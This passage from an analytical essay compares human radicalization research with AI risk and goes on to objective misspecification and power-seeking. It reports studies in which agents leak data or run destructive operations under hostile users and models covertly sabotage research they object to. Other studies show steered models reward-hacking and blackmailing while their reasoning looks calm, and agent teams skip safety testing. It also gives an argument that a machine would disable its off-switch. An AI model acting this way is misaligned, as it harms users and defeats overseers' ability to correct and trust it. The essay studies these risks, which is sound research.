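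Other mechanisms work on groups. When people who agree discuss a subject, their shared view usually becomes more extreme. Police pressure drives away the less committed, which leaves a harder core. Rival groups try to outdo each other for the same supporters, and factions within a group also compete. Isolation strengthens all these effects because members have nobody else to check their judgement against. The political sociologist Donatella della Porta found that in left-wing, right-wing, Basque and jihadist undergrounds, small cells that had lost touch with sympathizers cared more about protecting and avenging their own members than about the original cause.

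A third set of causes changes mass opinion: hatred of an enemy, the example of a martyr, and a government's overreaction to an attack, which wins the attackers new support.

This list only partly fits the four-factor hypothesis. It includes both personal and group grievances, and many forms of community. Despair appears mainly as escape from personal trouble, with little about giving up on lawful politics. No mechanism is specifically about identity, although outrage on behalf of a group requires some attachment to it. The list also includes status and excitement, which the hypothesis omits.

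Case histories of attackers don't show how many peaceful people had the same experiences. A study by Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King, which McCauley and Moskalenko summarize, addressed this by comparing 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslims who held radical views but were not violent. Both groups had experienced some social exclusion, distrusted their governments and hated Western foreign policy, and many in both had been through an identity crisis. Unlike the non-violent radicals, the terrorists loathed Western society, and they had a shallower understanding of Islam. Their social circles often had a culture of violence, peer pressure and a code of honour that rewarded fighting. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have joined political protests.

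If this is right, grievance and a troubled identity help explain radical opinions but do little to explain who becomes violent. The sample is small, though, and the researchers interviewed 20 of the 28 radicals but profiled the terrorists from court records and news reports. Radicals who could explain their faith in an interview would probably seem to understand it better than terrorists known only from those records and reports.

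Attackers who work alone are harder for the two-pyramids model to explain, because no group turns their opinions into action. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest there are two types. One type resembles school attackers and assassins: a planner with a grievance, weak social ties, mental health problems and some experience with weapons. They give Kaczynski as an example and think the way such a person describes his grievance may be accidental. Fleming's evidence that Kaczynski was sincere about wild nature counts against this.

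The other type is more relevant to the analogy. It consists of normal, socially connected people who have unusual sympathy for victims of injustice and come to feel a personal duty to punish those responsible. McCauley and Moskalenko's example is Clayton Waagner, an opponent of abortion who twice closed clinics across the United States by sending anthrax threats. They trace his turn to action to the moment when he held the body of his stillborn granddaughter and thought of all the similar bodies lost to abortion. Of the people they describe, Waagner comes closest to having been led to extreme action by moral beliefs alone, but by their account it still took grief to make him act.

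### What surveys and comparisons have measured

Wolfowicz and colleagues carried out the broadest statistical test of such factors. Their systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration covered research available up to March 2020 and combined 1,302 effect sizes from 127 studies and 206 samples, all from developed democracies. They distinguished radical attitudes (approving of political violence), radical intentions (being willing to take part in it) and radical behaviours (having taken part).

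They expressed each relationship as a correlation. Zero means that two things are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means that they go together perfectly, in the same or in opposite directions. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two have in common, so a correlation of 0.30, which the reviewers call moderate, corresponds to 9 per cent. The measures closest to the four factors gave these results:

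| Measure | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance: sense of injustice | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Grievance: own group worse off than others | 0.16 | 0.36 | no estimate |
| Grievance: anger | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Identity: identifying with a group | 0.07 | 0.25 | no estimate |
| Identity: thinking one's group superior | 0.34 | 0.37 | no estimate |
| Community: deviant or radical peers | 0.17 | no estimate | 0.30 |
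| Community: online contact with extremists | no estimate | no estimate | 0.31 |
| Despair: depression | 0.00* | no estimate | no estimate |
| Despair: low attachment to life | 0.41 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Despair: feeling of political influence | −0.05* | 0.09* | no estimate |
| Radical attitudes themselves | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Community is the best-supported correlate of actual violence. Its two measures each have a correlation with behaviour of about 0.30, twice that of a sense of injustice. The figure for peers depends heavily on one of the four results behind it, falling from 0.30 to 0.18 when that result is left out. The peers also include ordinary delinquents, so some of the correlation may come from associating with delinquents of any kind.

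Grievance is more strongly correlated with intending to act than with having acted. Its correlation with intentions also varies by cause. For anger, that correlation was 0.46 in studies of Islamism, 0.31 in studies of left-wing causes and 0.11 in studies of no particular ideology. Left-wing causes are probably the closest of these to radical environmentalism, but the 0.31 figure is based on only three results.

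Merely identifying with a group has almost no correlation with approving of violence. Identity fusion, in which a person's identity merges with the group's, has a much larger correlation (0.52) with willingness to take part in violence. That fits the idea that identity makes sacrifices bearable, since a person who feels one with the group may count its survival as his own. Terror management theory offers a similar explanation, that people fear death less if they belong to something that will outlast them. Experiments based on the theory found that thinking about death increased Iranian students' support for suicide attacks on the United States and American conservatives' support for extreme military force. But the fusion figure comes from only 650 people, and no study in the review measured how identity relates to behaviour.

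The results for despair are the most confusing. Depression is unrelated to radical attitudes, while low attachment to life has one of the largest correlations in the review, though it is based on only three results, which vary widely. In the hypothesis, despair matters because it rules out lawful alternatives, and neither measure captures that. Political efficacy, the feeling of having some influence on politics, comes closer. If people turned to violence because they had lost faith in politics, those who felt powerless should approve of it more, but the relationship is close to zero.

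Having been in prison, for any offence, had the largest correlation with violent behaviour (0.63), and it is unrelated to any of the four factors. A criminal record (0.35), low self-control (0.28) and thrill-seeking (0.19) also correlated with violence. Wolfowicz and colleagues conclude that the factors behind ordinary crime matter more than much of what anti-radicalization programmes look for. People who readily break rules seem more likely to do so for a cause as well.

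None of these correlations establishes a cause. In 186 of the 206 samples, researchers measured everything at a single time, so they could not tell which came first. A man who joins a violent group to be with his brother may learn its grievances there and later report them sincerely in a survey. Someone who already approves of violence may look for friends who agree. Nine samples followed people over time, but the intervals were short and began after the radical attitudes had formed. Comparisons of known attackers with other people are better at showing the order of events, since many of the experiences they recorded, such as imprisonment, came before the attack.

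The behaviours also include acts milder than killing, such as violence against property and non-lethal violence against people, so an arsonist could count alongside a bomber. Of the 206 samples, 96 dealt with no particular ideology or a mixture, 75 with Islamism, 23 with left-wing causes and nine with right-wing ones. The review lists none specifically on environmental extremism. Most factors did not differ significantly between ideologies, which gives some reason to apply the results to people who commit violence on behalf of nature.

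A few experiments support a causal role for community. In one that Wolfowicz and colleagues describe, talking with peers changed whether people chose radical or moderate political solutions, but the move to a radical solution depended on whether they already thought such action legitimate. In two others, people the experimenters had excluded or ostracized became more willing to join a radical group and act violently for it. Saying in an experiment that one is willing to act violently is very different from doing it. Still, the result about peers suggests that other people may make violence likely among those whose beliefs already make it acceptable.

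This evidence supports only a weak form of the causal premise. Ecological values, or a conclusion like Linkola's, could be a necessary part of what moves some people to kill, but they are seldom enough on their own.

Having the means to act also matters, and other people often supply them. Humam al-Balawi wrote fierce jihadist posts online for months but took no violent action. Then Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan, and he blew himself up at a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan. According to McCauley and Moskalenko, means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people with radical opinions act.

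### Do terrorists want what they say they want?

The causal premise relies on violent people's own accounts of their values. The political scientist Max Abrahms argued in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008) that this is a mistake. He criticized the strategic model, in which terrorists have stable political goals, weigh the alternatives and choose violence when they expect it to achieve more. He compared the model with the records of dozens of organizations since the late 1960s and found seven habits it could not explain.

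Terrorist groups often persist even when their attacks fail to achieve their goals. Abrahms studied 28 well-known campaigns and found that none of the organizations had achieved its stated policy goals by attacking civilians. He also observed that terrorist groups change their goals, reject compromises that would give them much of what they ask for, and fight rivals with identical platforms more than their declared enemy. They often continue after the original complaint has been resolved. ITS would fit this pattern, since it gave up on halting technological progress but continued its attacks.

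Abrahms also found that violence was not a last resort. Countries with more freedom of speech and assembly have more terrorist organizations, although their citizens have more ways to seek change peacefully. Della Porta and the political scientist Sidney Tarrow found that in Italy in the 1960s and 1970s, terrorism was among the forms of protest from the beginning, while lawful protest was still possible. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that despair removes the alternatives to violence, because people are unlikely to have lost faith in protest before trying it.

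The evidence on freedom is weaker than the Italian evidence. Any group, including a terrorist one, is easier to organize in a free country, and despair depends on whether a person *believes* that lawful means can work. Della Porta's later work is more compatible with despair as a cause of violence. In the groups she studied, violence emerged from escalating conflict, especially when the authorities suppressed non-violent activism or when it was failing.

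Hopelessness about one's own life doesn't explain suicide attacks well either. A team led by the psychologist Ariel Merari interviewed the families of 32 of 34 suicide bombers in Israel and the Palestinian territories, as well as surviving attackers and recruiters. According to a 2003 review by the anthropologist Scott Atran, quoted in the essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, the bombers did not express hopelessness or a sense of having nothing to lose. Merari held the recruiting organizations mostly responsible, because their trainers worked with cells of three to six people to build a shared commitment to die.

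Abrahms thought that terrorists were rational people pursuing close ties with fellow terrorists rather than political victory. On that view, a group that never wins can still give its members those ties, and disbanding after a victory would take them away. The same essay cites a study of Colombian insurgents who stayed with their groups until the groups demobilized. They stayed partly for social and practical reasons and because membership made them feel important, but also because they shared the group's beliefs.

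Staniland, Chenoweth and colleagues (2009) replied in *What Makes Terrorists Tick* that Abrahms had found real weaknesses in the strategic model but went too far in rejecting it. They argued that a strategic account can explain his seven puzzles once researchers look at what happens inside groups. For example, a leader whose immediate aim is his organization's survival would be acting strategically if he refused a good compromise because accepting it would send his best fighters to a rival.

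A violent group's failure is also weak evidence for the solidarity argument, because people often sincerely pursue goals by methods that don't work. Solidarity explains why people stay in a violent group better than it explains why they chose that group over the many peaceful ones where they could also have found close friends. Beliefs may explain why one lonely person joins a forest blockade and another a radical mosque. If so, values influence who gets involved and what they attack, while friendships keep them there when the violence achieves nothing.

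Abrahms's argument is about organizations that attack civilians, so it applies less to people who burn buildings at night while trying not to hurt anyone. For a group like ITS, it implies that ecological values explain much less than the group's own texts suggest.

### What holds people back

In the Campbell review, the strongest protective factor against radical attitudes was the belief that one has a duty to obey the law, with a correlation of −0.55. This is unsurprising, because someone who thinks that laws bind everyone will rarely approve of bombings. The belief was more weakly correlated with behaviour, at −0.22. Regarding the law as legitimate (−0.17), attachment to school (−0.11) and involved parents (−0.06) were also associated with less violence, though the last correlation is too small to matter much for any one person.

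The arsonists of the Earth Liberation Front had a strong grievance and were willing to risk prison, but most of them stopped short of attacking people. Respect for the law cannot explain why they didn't kill, since they were already breaking it. On the action pyramid, most of them were radicals, who break the law for a cause. Thousands of ecological crimes with almost no deaths suggest that people can stay at one level of the pyramid for years. If radicalization were a slippery slope, we would expect more of them to have continued upwards, since a person who has burned down an empty building has only a few more steps to take.

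A study of extremist groups also suggests a break between radicals and terrorists. Peter Suedfeld, Ryan Cross and Michael Logan classified 15 groups as activist, radical or terrorist based on their record, then analysed the text of their websites. Activist and radical groups hardly differed. Terrorist groups showed more concern with power and wrote in less complex terms. Fifteen groups are too few to settle much, but the result fits the record of the saboteurs, who seem to have had more in common with lawful protesters than with people who kill.

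The saboteurs' own rule against harming life, and the sense of the sacred that Taylor found among them, are therefore more likely explanations for their restraint than anything in the surveys. Such a rule works as a side constraint, leaving the grievance and the goal unchanged. The community can also support the rule, although the hypothesis treated the community only as a source of approval for violence. Loyalty to the group can help someone carry out an arson, but it also makes killing less likely if the person's friends would be horrified by it.

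Calculation can also keep people from violence. The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Arie Kruglanski, whose work Wolfowicz and colleagues draw on, describe people as comparing actions by how well each seems to serve their goals. Many people with radical opinions conclude that peaceful methods will achieve more. This restraint is less dependable than a rule, because it disappears as soon as violence looks effective.

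Public opinion is another restraint. McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, call for more attention to what people think the public believes, which they think can encourage or discourage political violence. The outcry over the 1987 tree-spiking injury may have discouraged violence this way. Such disapproval affects only people who care what others think of them, and someone can care about forests without caring about that.

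## Whether AI systems have grievances, identity, community or despair

The woman who wants to save an old forest has a company to blame, a cause she belongs to, friends who approve of her plan and no faith left in petitions. According to the pathway claim, something similar could lead an AI to harm people. An AI might have states like hers, or it might have something quite different that has the same effects, such as singling out a target or ruling out peaceful methods. Whether it has either depends heavily on whether it is an optimizer with a written objective or a language-model agent.

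### Optimizers

A program might control the gates of a dam to maximize the number of salmon in the river below. It would not believe that the farmers who take water from the river have wronged anyone. It would not need a grievance to pick out a target, because anything that lowers the salmon count is already an obstacle, or to overcome a reluctance to do harm, because it has none.

The program also belongs to no group. It can't be imprisoned, so it doesn't need an identity to make prison bearable. It works without anyone's approval and gets its equipment from the engineers who connected it to the gates.

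The program also does not have to despair of permitted methods before it uses harmful ones. It compares all available actions from the start, and it would flood a farm it could have spared if the flooding produced one more salmon.

The pathway claim is therefore false for an optimizer. This isn't reassuring, because an optimizer also lacks the reluctance that probably keeps many people with extreme beliefs from hurting anyone.

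### Complaints from overworked agents

A language-model agent is a harder case, because it has learned from a great deal of text by people with grievances and can write as they do. The economist Alex Imas, in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, describes an experiment on whether bad working conditions would lead agents to write this way. The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and asked it to summarize a technical document. A manager quickly accepted the work of half the agents. The other half went through five or six rounds in which the manager rejected adequate summaries without explaining what was wrong.

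The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's manner and whether poor performers risked being shut down and replaced. In one version, a coin toss decided who earned more. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. At the end of each session, the agent answered a survey of political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

Agents that did the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The largest change was in their agreement that society needs radical restructuring. The shift was small, between 2 and 5 per cent of the scale, or about a third of a point at most. Claude's shift was still 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is fairly large by the usual convention and implies that its answers varied little between sessions. Claude also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, while the other two models did not.

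If these agents had something like a grievance, unfair treatment should have affected their attitudes. A worker who loses pay on a coin toss has a clearer complaint than one with a dull task, yet neither the pay nor the manager's manner made much difference. Repeated rejection without a reason is also unfair, so the result doesn't rule out something like a grievance. But an agent that kept track of wrongs done to it should have responded to the other wrongs as well.

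In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future instances of themselves. New agents that read notes from the repetitive condition expressed some of the same discontent, although their own work was easy. The notes rarely mentioned politics. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to guard against "the frustration of being unheard" and then to carry out the task as given. Imas did not measure whether discontented agents behaved differently. He thinks they might shirk or sabotage their work, but leaves the question to later research.

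In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured what six models did in 210 workplace tasks where an agent could leak restricted information, carry out a destructive operation or do deficient work. Each task had 16 versions, which differed in how the user treated the agent, what other agents told it and what its stored memories contained. The rate of unauthorized disclosure was 46.8 percentage points higher with a hostile user than with a supportive one, and the rate of destructive operations was 45.9 points higher. Resentful and suspicious memories raised both rates by almost 37 points compared with memories that encouraged caution.

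This looks like the conduct of an aggrieved employee, and Luo and colleagues compare it with research on abusive bosses. But the hostile user's messages also pressed the agent to skip checks, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations. An agent that then leaks a file has done what its user asked, whereas an aggrieved employee would want to thwart the boss. The memories had a similar flaw, because some recorded precedents for acting first and getting approval later. To separate resentment from obedience, the experiment would have needed a user who insulted the agent but asked for nothing improper.

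Some of the results are also hard to explain by resentment. Unauthorized disclosure rose from 16.5 per cent with no bad influence to 60.1 per cent with two, but fell to 50.3 per cent with all three (the user, the other agents and the memories). A supportive user and cautious colleagues made agents with resentful memories 14.5 percentage points more likely to do something harmful, although such company would calm most resentful people. Luo and colleagues deny that current agents feel injustice or retaliate as people do, and attribute the behaviour to inference from instructions, messages and memories.

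A moral objection may come closer to a grievance than any complaint about working conditions. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it found transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. People can have grievances about harm to things they care about, and a model trained to value ecosystems might similarly object to an instruction to drain a marsh. But the model could object the first time it read the instruction, with no history of injury, so the objection fits the reasoning claim better than the pathway claim.

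### Desperation inside a model

The complaints were only text, and text is poor evidence of what produced it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character who felt that emotion. A model's activity at each point in a text is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged this activity over the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. After some further cleaning, this gave them a vector for each emotion, a pattern of activity that represents the concept.

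To check whether such a vector responds only to emotional words, the researchers gave the model a message from a user who felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and varied only the dose. At a dangerous dose, activity along the "terrified" vector increased, although the user still sounded happy. The model evidently represented the danger of the situation and not just the tone of the message.

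The researchers could also steer the model by adding a vector to its activity while it was running. When they added "hostile" activity as the model read about a possible task, the model became less likely to prefer that task. This shows that these patterns help cause what the model does.

Raising the "desperate" emotion vector increased the model's rate of reward hacking from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent. Reward hacking means meeting the measure of success without doing the job, for example by writing code that passes its checks but does not solve the problem. The Decoder reports that raising the "calm" vector reduced reward hacking. Emotion vectors also affected how often the model used blackmail in safety tests. Even without steering, "desperate" activity grew in the steps just before the model took a shortcut.

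This comes close to the role of despair in the hypothesis about people, since the model turned to cheating as activity associated with desperation increased. Blackmail is a stronger comparison than cheating because it has a victim.

The comparison is weaker on duration. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that the assistant has an emotional state that persists in its neural activity. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, which may belong to the user or to a character in a story. The model can draw on earlier text, so a long record of failures might keep activating "desperate", but this is still different from a despair that lasts for months and affects which friends a person makes. The steering experiment also doesn't show how often ordinary work would produce activity as strong as the researchers added.

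Whether an agent writes despairing text does not reliably predict what it will do. In some cases the model cheated under "desperate" steering while its written reasoning stayed methodical and calm, so a developer who read only the text would have noticed nothing. The agents in Imas's experiment wrote about their discontent, but nobody knows whether they acted on it.

### Taking on a character

Sofroniew and colleagues compare an AI assistant to a character in a novel. A model first learns to predict text by all kinds of people, and its developers then train it to write as one assistant. The model draws on what it learned about people to fill in whatever the developers did not specify. It can also write as other characters, which could include an eco-extremist.

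On a social network for AI agents, one agent posted that it was "not a tool" and called its safety training a muzzle. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) reproduces the post and its replies, in which another agent offers solidarity on behalf of a union of processors. The post alone does not show whether a person instructed the agent to write it.

Someone who joins a radical group risks friendships, liberty and self-respect, while an agent that writes about solidarity has no comparable stake. The same model could argue the employer's side in its next conversation. A model that convincingly imitated an eco-extremist would have copied the results of someone else's radicalization from text, without going through the process that radicalizes people.

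### Groups of models

Contact with deviant or radical people was the best supported of the four factors in the research on human violence, so group effects in AI deserve more attention than complaints about work. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and five openly available models moral dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would produce a better overall result. In one condition, a model considered each dilemma alone and rated how acceptable the harmful action was from 1 to 7. In the other, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, tried to agree, and then reflected privately.

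The groups rated harmful actions as more acceptable than single models did in personal dilemmas, where someone has to harm a person directly, for instance by pushing him to his death to save five others. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high for groups as for single models. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly from each other. The effect varied by model, from odds about five times as high for Gemma 3 to about 1.8 times for GPT-4.1, whose ratings changed significantly only in groups of three. In impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that will kill one person and save several, discussion made no significant difference.

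Human groups move in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes people more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues think the models changed for other reasons, some because they became more impartial between people and others because they became more willing to break moral rules. This explanation is less well supported than the main result, because the paper reports that groups became more impartial overall, but most of its figures for individual models have the opposite sign.

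The dilemmas involve trade-offs between people, so they don't show whether a group of models would sacrifice anyone to protect a forest. The models also gave only ratings, which may not match how they would act. Still, discussion seems to have weakened something like a side constraint against harming a person directly. The copies had no friendships or shared enemy, so a group can have this effect without most of what makes a human community.

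*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined what groups of agents build. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, and a missed case meant death. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the result showed how the agents had weighed patients against money. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coders. The researchers ran most versions about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

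Teams of agents usually built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. In another task, agents building a news recommender had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Evidently, a more capable model does not guarantee a safer team, and a good result on one task does not predict a good result on another.

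Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would miss patients, and to fix it once they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. They explained the recommender results less well, and consistently for only one model.

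The agents mostly kept to their own assignments, which is often what a user wants. They did not encourage each other to let patients die, which makes this very different from what happens in a radical cell. The same thing could happen in ecological work if several agents shared the job of restoring a floodplain. One might plan the levee breach and another the planting, and none might check whether anyone lived downstream.

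The remedy also differs. Safety improved most reliably when the manager documented the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Putting one member in charge of safety would do little to moderate a cell of bombers, because its members intend the harm.

In *Workerville*, colleagues that treated shortcuts as normal also raised destructive operations by 47.5 points compared with colleagues that urged caution. But these colleagues, like the hostile user, encouraged the misconduct directly. Cautious colleagues had a much smaller effect against a hostile user, reducing disclosures by 6.3 points and destructive operations by 8.8. The friends of an Earth Liberation Front arsonist may have helped keep him from killing, but other agents seem to be a weaker restraint.

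Agents have also cooperated outside experiments. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes agents that used a shared wiki to help each other with their tasks. Each agent had a reason to use the wiki whether or not it had any loyalty to the others.

### Debates about saving nature

Only one of these experiments dealt with the defence of nature. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, had models debate ten questions. One was about the most effective way to stop the exploitation of natural resources and animals, "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". In debates among commercial models (all now old), including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5, a human expert joined in to provoke the models. In debates among openly available models, two of the models did the provoking, and one of them,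 TinyLlama, proposed that AI should govern to enforce ecological balance.

The commercial models mostly made comments that were scored as protecting humans and carrying a manageable risk. They often disagreed, politely, with the human provocateur. The questions about nature and animals drew some of the riskier comments, and responses to them also tended to favor protecting ecosystems. The open models varied more and changed their positions more often. Two of them, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, frequently agreed with the provocateurs.

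The prompts make any drastic answer hard to interpret. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues worded the question about nature to put non-human life first and invite extreme solutions, and their opening instructions described the issue as existential and allowed radical approaches. In a further experiment, they assigned roles, including a conservation advocate that put ecological preservation above everything else. A model that recommended something extreme under these conditions may simply have been following instructions. The mostly protective answers are somewhat more impressive because the models gave them despite the prompts.

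The scoring is another weakness. ChatGPT, which also took part in the debates, assigned each comment to a risk category. The researchers checked its labels by grouping comments with similar meanings and seeing whether one label dominated each group. This can show that the labels were consistent, but it would miss mistakes that ChatGPT made consistently. Their measure of opinion change combined shifts in meaning, emotional tone and text complexity, so a model could score as less firm in its opinion just by writing in a gloomier or more elaborate style.

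The study is therefore weak evidence that other models can talk a model into extreme ecological views. Agreement in a debate might just be politeness, and the models had no chance to act on what they said.

### Whether imitation matters

A commenter on Imas's post objected that the agents had not developed political attitudes. The commenter argued that human class consciousness depends on material interests, a body and economic dependence, all of which the agents lacked, and that the agents had instead recognized and completed a familiar pattern, the frustrated worker under a bad manager. Imas accepts that the agents may have been playing a role, but replies that the role could still affect people, because an agent that decides insurance claims or shortlists job applicants might decide differently in one role than in another.

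The research on emotion vectors supports this reply. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that Claude feels desperate, but they found that activity in its "desperate" vector made it cheat. Blackmail by an AI would likewise harm the victim just as much if the AI felt nothing.

But the pathway claim uses what we know about people to predict what an AI will do, so it requires the imitation to respond to circumstances roughly as a person would, not just to cause harm. An actor playing a man in a rage can break a real chair, but a psychologist who studies rage could not predict when, because that depends on the script. The agents in these experiments often did not respond as people would. Pay decided by a coin toss had little effect on them, and kind treatment made the ones with resentful memories behave worse. The imitation objection therefore does little to show that such agents are safe, but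 it counts against using human radicalization to forecast their behaviour.

### A verdict on each factor

Language-model agents have at most a weak counterpart to grievance. They can write like people who feel wronged, and a few minutes of tedious work is enough to shift what they write. There is no good evidence that such complaints lead to harmful action, because the agents that did harm after hostile treatment were also under pressure to do it.

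Identity has no real counterpart in AI systems. A model can adopt a character, but it lacks the stake in a group that makes identity powerful in people.

AI systems have a partial counterpart to despair, and it has a demonstrated effect on their behaviour. But despair has the weakest support of these factors in the research on people, which is a problem for the pathway claim. Even a close match between AI systems and people on despair would therefore reveal little about a route to killing.

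Community gives the pathway claim its best support, since groups can make both people and models behave worse, though mostly in different ways. People in violent groups become loyal to each other and learn to approve of harm. Discussion also made models more accepting of harm, but the damage in the sepsis task came largely from agents that left safety to someone else.

For language-model agents, only a much weaker version of the pathway claim holds, which is that tedious work, bad company, internal "desperation" and shared responsibility can each change what an agent writes or does. None of these effects depended on ecological values. They could appear just as easily in an agent that schedules deliveries, so they give no particular reason to fear an agent with ecological values.

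## How an ecological objective could harm people without hostility

An optimizer that controls a dam will flood a farm to gain one more salmon only if its objective gives the farm too little weight. Nobody has to dislike farmers for this to happen. A fisheries agency might ask an engineer for more salmon, and the engineer might write an objective that counts only salmon.

In what Stuart Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell argued in *If We Succeed* (2022) that a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. The machine would not need to become conscious or invent a goal of its own.

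### The ocean example

The oceans become more acidic as they absorb carbon dioxide from the air. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines that people ask a machine to reverse this. The machine develops a catalyst that speeds up a reaction between the sea and the atmosphere, and the water quickly returns to its earlier acidity. The reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

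The people in this story presumably want healthy oceans, but health is hard to measure, so they measure pH instead. A good pH does not guarantee a healthy ocean. Oxygen levels in surface water depend on oxygen levels in the air, so the catalyst would eventually leave less oxygen for fish too.

Animals can also exploit a reward for a measurable stand-in for the real goal. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler gave it fish for bringing him trash. The dolphin hid trash in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces to earn more fish. Similarly, if a government rewarded an AI for the number of bird species that microphones detected in a forest, the AI could raise its score by playing recordings of birdsong.

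The ocean objective also leaves out the air that people breathe. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes Russell's general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often set the others to extreme values. This happens when the system can improve a variable the objective counts by sacrificing one it omits. If using up more oxygen brings the pH closer to its target, and the objective gives oxygen no value, nothing in the objective would lead the system to save any. If changing an omitted variable doesn't help meet the objective, that variable may stay where it was.

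Russell probably overstates the danger of losing a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen. People in Bogotá, about 2,600 metres above sea level, breathe air with roughly a quarter less oxygen than coastal air. But the objective would also have permitted a reaction that used up all the oxygen in the atmosphere.

The harm a solution does also depends on how widely the machine can search. A weak system might consider only familiar remedies, such as spreading alkaline minerals in the water, whose side effects scientists can study. A stronger one can find reactions that no chemist has thought of. The same objective can therefore be harmless for years and become dangerous when someone gives it to a more capable system. Russell quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1964 that people's partial and inadequate statements of their purposes had done little damage only because their technology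 was limited.

### Why an optimizer might seek power

The machine in the ocean example needs only a catalyst, but a larger project would take money, equipment and time. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one into them. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that they don't need such an instinct. His book gives the example of a machine that fetches coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off first, so disabling the switch becomes a step towards getting the coffee.

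A system restoring a river basin could use money to buy farms and political influence to have farming there banned. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* compares such behaviour with that of the chess computer Deep Blue, which chose moves that led towards checkmate without desiring anything. An AI assistant looking for a good television at a good price has many more moves available, and these might include misleading a seller, which it could do without malice.

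This reasoning applies only to a system that can represent its own shutdown, or the uses of money, and can act accordingly. The dam program only opens and closes gates, so it is unlikely to protect itself or seek influence.

### A worked example

Ecologists have long observed that larger areas hold more species, with diminishing returns. A common formula makes the number of species proportional to the area raised to a power of about 0.25, so doubling an area adds about 19 per cent more species. Suppose that people use a share *h* of the land and that wild species survive only on the rest. Then:

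species kept = (1 − *h*)^0.25

This is too simple for real planning, since many species live on farms and in cities. But it allows an exact comparison of four objectives:

| What the optimizer maximizes | Land people use | Species kept |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 0% | 100% |
| Species + 0.2√*h* | about 13% | 97% |
| Species + 0.2*h* | 0% | 100% |
| Species, with *h* at least 0.4 | 40% | 88% |

An optimizer that counts only species leaves people no land at all. This looks absurd, because 84 per cent of species would survive if people used half the land, and 97 per cent would if they used a tenth. Taking that last tenth saves less than 3 per cent of species and leaves people with nowhere to live, but the formula counts only the species.

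A developer could add a term for human benefit. In the second row the term is 0.2√*h*, which values the first land people get most highly because they need some land to survive. The total is highest when *h* is about 0.13, where the benefit to people from a little more land equals the loss in species. People who had been using half the land would still lose about three quarters of what they had.

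The result is very sensitive to choices that are hard to justify. For people to keep half the land, the weight on human benefit would have to be about 0.6, three times as high. The shape of the benefit term matters as much as its weight. In the third row, benefit increases in direct proportion to land, and the best value of *h* is again zero because the loss of species outweighs the human benefit from even the first bit of land. A developer could truthfully say that this objective includes human welfare, even though maximizing it would leave people no land.

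The outcome also depends on the available options. If the optimizer with the square-root term could choose only between leaving people half the land and leaving them none, it would leave them none, because that option totals 1 and the other totals 0.98.

A floor under *h* is more dependable. In the last row, the optimizer gives people exactly 40 per cent of the land, the least the rule allows. The floor works as a side constraint, since no number of extra species can justify going below it. But it protects only the amount of land, so the optimizer could give people 40 per cent that is mostly desert and ice, or plan for a tiny population that uses 40 per cent of the land.

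In a similar example from Russell, a passenger asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, and it drives at 180 miles an hour. If the passenger adds that it must obey the speed limit, it swerves through traffic to stay at the limit. Engineers could eventually produce something like a good driver by adding enough rules, because they can discover most of the failures in simulators and road tests, but nobody can run such tests on a system that affects the whole world.

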